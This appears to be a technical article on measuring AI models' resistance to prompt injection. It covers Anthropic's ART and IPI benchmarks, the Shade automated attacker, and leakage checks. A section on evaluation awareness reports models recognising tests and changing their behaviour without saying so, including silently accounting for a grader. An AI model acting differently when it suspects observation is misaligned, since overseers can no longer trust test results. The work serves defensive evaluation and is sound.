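If attacks always succeed in one of the 19 scenarios and never in the others, the model scores 5.3%. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by the equivalent of about three scenarios, and with thinking on, Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.8 by less than one. Thinking appears to hurt in the first and third rows and help in the other two, which may be noise. Anthropic couldn't investigate the odd result for Opus 4.6 because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. Keeping a corpus from developers protects it against leakage but also stops them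 from reading the failures.

Only one model seems to have kept the attack success rate close to zero over 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives a rate of 0.1% for one attempt and "near-zero" for 100. The notes are a weak source. Their one-attempt rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, about 18% and 14%, look more like rates for 100 attempts.

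By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic considered ART less informative because attack success rates were so low that noise mattered, the attacks and scenarios dated from earlier models, and it covered only tool use. In the Sonnet 5 card of 30 June 2026, Anthropic replaced ART as its main injection benchmark and reported it one last time, beside the new Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. The Opus 5 card, published on 24 July, doesn't include ART.

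ART may still have been useful to teams choosing between the non-Claude models in the comparison. Sonnet 5 did better on it than all of those models, so their scores might still have differed from one another.

The IPI benchmark may not remain useful for long for Claude models either. Anthropic reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, and it later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark. With 28 scenarios, 2.0% is equivalent to about half a scenario. The best result from another company, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, leaves much more room for improvement.

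### An attacker trained on older models

Anthropic's coding test uses a fixed set of 40 scenarios and an automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Early in 2026, Shade almost stopped finding attacks that worked. None succeeded against Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported none against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and used it against newer models in the same scenarios. The training included weaker models, presumably because an attacker that learns from its successes makes slow progress when it has none.

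What the attacker learned from those models stays fixed while the models under test change, so results within one version are fairly repeatable. The original attacker succeeded in 17.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.5 with thinking in one card and 18.3% in the next, and it broke 70% of the scenarios both times.

Results from different versions aren't comparable. Sonnet 4.6 without thinking had an attack success rate of 0.1% with the original attacker and 45.26% with the new one. Anthropic warns that even within the new version, Sonnet 4.6's rate isn't comparable with other models' rates, because the attacker had practised on Sonnet 4.6.

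Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are a fairer comparison, because Anthropic lists neither among the models used for that training. With thinking on, the ASR of attacks learned on older models fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. This matters to customers because many real attackers reuse what worked before. But we can't infer from this drop how Opus 5 would do against an attacker that had practised on newer models.

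Anthropic's September tests suggest how large that gap can be. Against a retrained Shade, the attack success rate was about 91% for Opus 5, with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in place, and 19% for Sonnet 5. In July, both models' rates had appeared about equal, near zero. If the retraining included attacks on Opus 5, that accounts for some of the 91%, but a real attacker can practise on Opus 5 too.

Human attackers also succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against Sonnet 4.6, so Shade's training on Sonnet 4.6 can't be the whole reason for the difference in its success rates. In a one-week bug bounty before Sonnet 5's release, 0.1% of attempts in the coding scenarios succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 3.3% against Sonnet 4.6. Shade's rates were 0.31% and 12.71%, respectively.

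### Does test recognition affect injection results?

Nearly all the evidence on test recognition comes from tests of whether a model misbehaves or helps a user do harm. Anthropic's system cards describe effects that are noticeable but limited:

- Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of audit investigations. After studying the model's internal activity, Anthropic concluded that its behaviour would have been only slightly worse if it had been much less aware of being tested.
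- For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a moderate effect, mainly on how readily the model cooperated with misuse.
- Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested in 6% of runs in Anthropic's most realistic evaluation of this kind. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour were modest.
- Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than other recent models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Its internal activity also showed cases in which it took a grader into account without mentioning one.

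Counting a model's remarks about tests is therefore not enough. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes similar evidence that Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis of 32,000 runs on six models, features of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' own remarks did, though this result is only a correlation.

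*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* goes further by finding the internal activity linked to test awareness in open-weight models, increasing or decreasing it, and measuring how the models' behaviour on safety tasks changes. The paper notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks there are no real consequences, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. The problem is also unlikely to go away by itself. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which remarks about being tested became more common, even though the researchers had removed such remarks from the examples used at the start.

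None of these results measures how often recognising a test changes the outcome of a prompt injection. Of the models Apollo Research had evaluated, Muse Spark talked the most about being tested, and it was also the most robust non-Claude model on the IPI benchmark, but that could easily be a coincidence.

Injection tests have an extra complication, because a model *should* notice that a planted instruction is suspicious. If it writes "this looks like an injection, possibly a test" and carries on with the user's task, the transcript can't show whether it ignored the instruction because it suspected an injection or because it suspected a test. Suspecting an injection might have been enough for it to do the same in real use.

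An experiment could help show whether the new model resists more attacks because it recognises the test. The team puts the same attack and task in two mailboxes, one with five emails from people called Test User and one with several hundred ordinary emails. If the new model resists the attack much more often in the artificial mailbox and the old model doesn't, recognition is a plausible explanation. A fuller mailbox also makes the task harder, so the team needs attack-free runs in both.

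### Finding out why ASR fell

The easiest check is whether the agent read the attack. Suppose the old model reads the planted text in 950 of 1,000 attempts and carries out its instruction in 57, while the new model reads it in 700 and carries it out in 42. The attack success rate falls from 5.7% to 4.2%, but among attempts where the model read the text, the rate is 6.0% for both.

Anthropic has used two methods in its browser tests to deal with injections that a model never views. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it counted only the injections each model had viewed, so the scores for different models could cover different cases. Its later set of 129 environments includes only those in which the model always views the attack. All the models face the same cases, but the set leaves out tasks in which a sensible agent might never open the dangerous page.

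**Held-out twins** are the best check for leakage. For each case, the team writes a second one with the same goal, tool, injection location and technique, but different wording and details. It tosses a coin to decide which one goes into the public corpus and keeps the other private. Without the coin toss, people would tend to publish their better examples, making the two sets unequal from the start.

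Suppose there are 200 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Public cases | Held-out twins |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 24 successes (12%) | 26 successes (13%) |
| New model | 6 successes (3%) | 18 successes (9%) |

ASR fell by nine points on the public cases but only four on the twins, so about five points of the improvement seem specific to the public cases. The team can use the exact test used for model upgrades to check whether chance could explain the gap on the new model. If both attacks succeed in four pairs, only the public attack in two, and only the twin in 14, *p* is 0.004. Leakage is a likely explanation because attacks from the two sets succeeded about equally often against the old model.

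Reworded attacks take less work to produce, because the team changes only the attack text and keeps the scenario. Rewording usually weakens a carefully tuned attack. If the reworded versions work better than the originals on the new model but not on the old one, the originals have probably leaked into the new model's training data. But if that data included many variants, the new model may resist the reworded versions too, and the check won't detect the leak.

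**Collecting fresh attacks** is the most expensive of these checks and the only one that can show whether the old corpus has aged. The team has several people attack the old and new models for the same number of hours each, without telling them which is which. If the new model resists the old corpus far better but people break both models about equally often, the old attacks are no longer a good test.

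This is roughly what a team should expect to see on the new model, compared with the old one:

| Cause of the fall in ASR | Public cases | Reworded attacks | Held-out twins | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more resistant | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Exact texts leaked | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Close variants leaked | Falls | Falls | Falls less | Little change |
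| The attacks aged | Falls | Falls | Falls | Little change |

More than one of these can be true of the same upgrade. Sonnet 5, for example, may have become more resistant while the attacks were also becoming outdated.

### Running the old and new corpora side by side

Once the old corpus no longer gives useful answers, the team can replace it as follows:

1. Set the trigger in advance. One reasonable choice is to start when the corpus could no longer detect a halving of the production model's ASR. With 1,140 independent cases per run and no pairing, that happens at about 4%.
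2. Keep a frozen core of old cases and run it on every new model. It can still reveal a regression after it has stopped showing improvements.
3. Put new cases into a new corpus version with its own manifest, and raise the comparability version. Never add them to the old version, even if there are only a few.
4. Run both versions on the same models, in the same harness and the same weeks, with and without the defence. Include the production model, its likely successor and at least one unrelated model.
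5. Continue the overlap through at least one model upgrade.
6. Plot two separate series, each labelled with its corpus version, and never join them into one line.

A hypothetical overlap shows why the last step matters. The old corpus has 200 cases, all for agents that call tools. The new one has 100 tool-calling cases and 100 in which the agent operates a graphical interface.

| Model | Old corpus | New corpus | New tool cases | New graphical cases |
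|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| C | 1% | 24% | 4% | 44% |

B is more robust than A on both corpora. But if the team upgrades from A to B in the same month that it changes corpora, a single line on the chart would rise from 10% to 18%, and anyone reading the chart would think the upgrade had made the product less safe.

Rescaling the old results doesn't help, because ASR on the new corpus is three times as high for A, 4.5 times as high for B and 24 times as high for C. A conversion based on A would have predicted 3% for C instead of the measured 24%.

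The order of B and C also changes. Their overall gap on the new corpus is six points, or about 1.5 standard errors if the cases are independent, so chance could explain it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gaps in the last two columns, where C is 12 points better in the tool cases and 24 points worse in the graphical ones. A team whose agent never uses a graphical interface should probably choose C, and one whose agent fills in web forms should choose B. Before deciding, both teams should check which models people attacked to collect the new cases. If the graphical cases came from attacks on C, its 44% may mostly reflect that.

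Something similar has happened in practice. In Anthropic's computer-use test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported both Opus models against both attackers. Adding Sonnet 4.5's result from the previous card gives an overlap of three models, here without extended thinking:

| Model | Original attacker, ASR per attempt | Stronger attacker, ASR per attempt |
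|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 20.0% |

The supposedly stronger attacker did worse than the original against Sonnet 4.5, which went from by far the weakest of the three models to marginally the best. With only 14 scenarios, the one-point difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 means very little, but the disappearance of a 28-point gap is harder to dismiss as noise. With thinking on, Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest against both attackers, so the reversal also depends on whether thinking is enabled.

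Anthropic's browser test changed even more, with no published overlap between the old and new versions. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, at least one attack succeeded against that model with thinking in 1.29% of 389 scenarios. In the Sonnet 5 card, which used new environments and attacks, the figure for the same model was 98 of 129 scenarios, or 76%.

### Recurring competitions or a permanent set

Dziemian and colleagues think static security benchmarks go out of date too quickly, and plan to hold more competitions with new scenarios and current models, aiming for quarterly updates. Their first competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant until the end, so the contestants apparently hadn't run out of ideas, which makes competitions a good source of new attacks.

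Bug bounties are less good at measuring change. Anthropic's first with Gray Swan had 12 scenarios, covering tool use, coding and browser use. The second had 11 new ones, and computer use replaced browser use. Opus 4.8 took part in both, but a difference between its two scores could come from the different scenarios or contestants. Comparisons within a round are safer because everyone faces the same scenarios and the organisers hide the models' names, although contestants still choose where to spend their time.

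Competitions also depend on timing. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when Anthropic published the model's system card. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 missed the previous round because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive. A team with a fixed corpus can test a model on release day, or months later if the model was unavailable earlier.

A live contest can approach saturation too. In the second bounty, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each had an overall attack success rate of only 0.19%. Opus 4.8 did better in tool use (0% compared with 0.35%), while Sonnet 5 did better in coding (0.1% compared with 0.41%). With three or four scenarios of each kind, neither difference is strong evidence.

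A team can therefore use a fixed set to measure change and competitions to supply the next version of that set. A small team can do this without prize money. Once a quarter, a few colleagues could spend a day attacking the current model and its likely successor, with both models under made-up names and equal time for each. Attacks that work again on a second run go into the next corpus version, with half held out and a note of which model each attack broke first.
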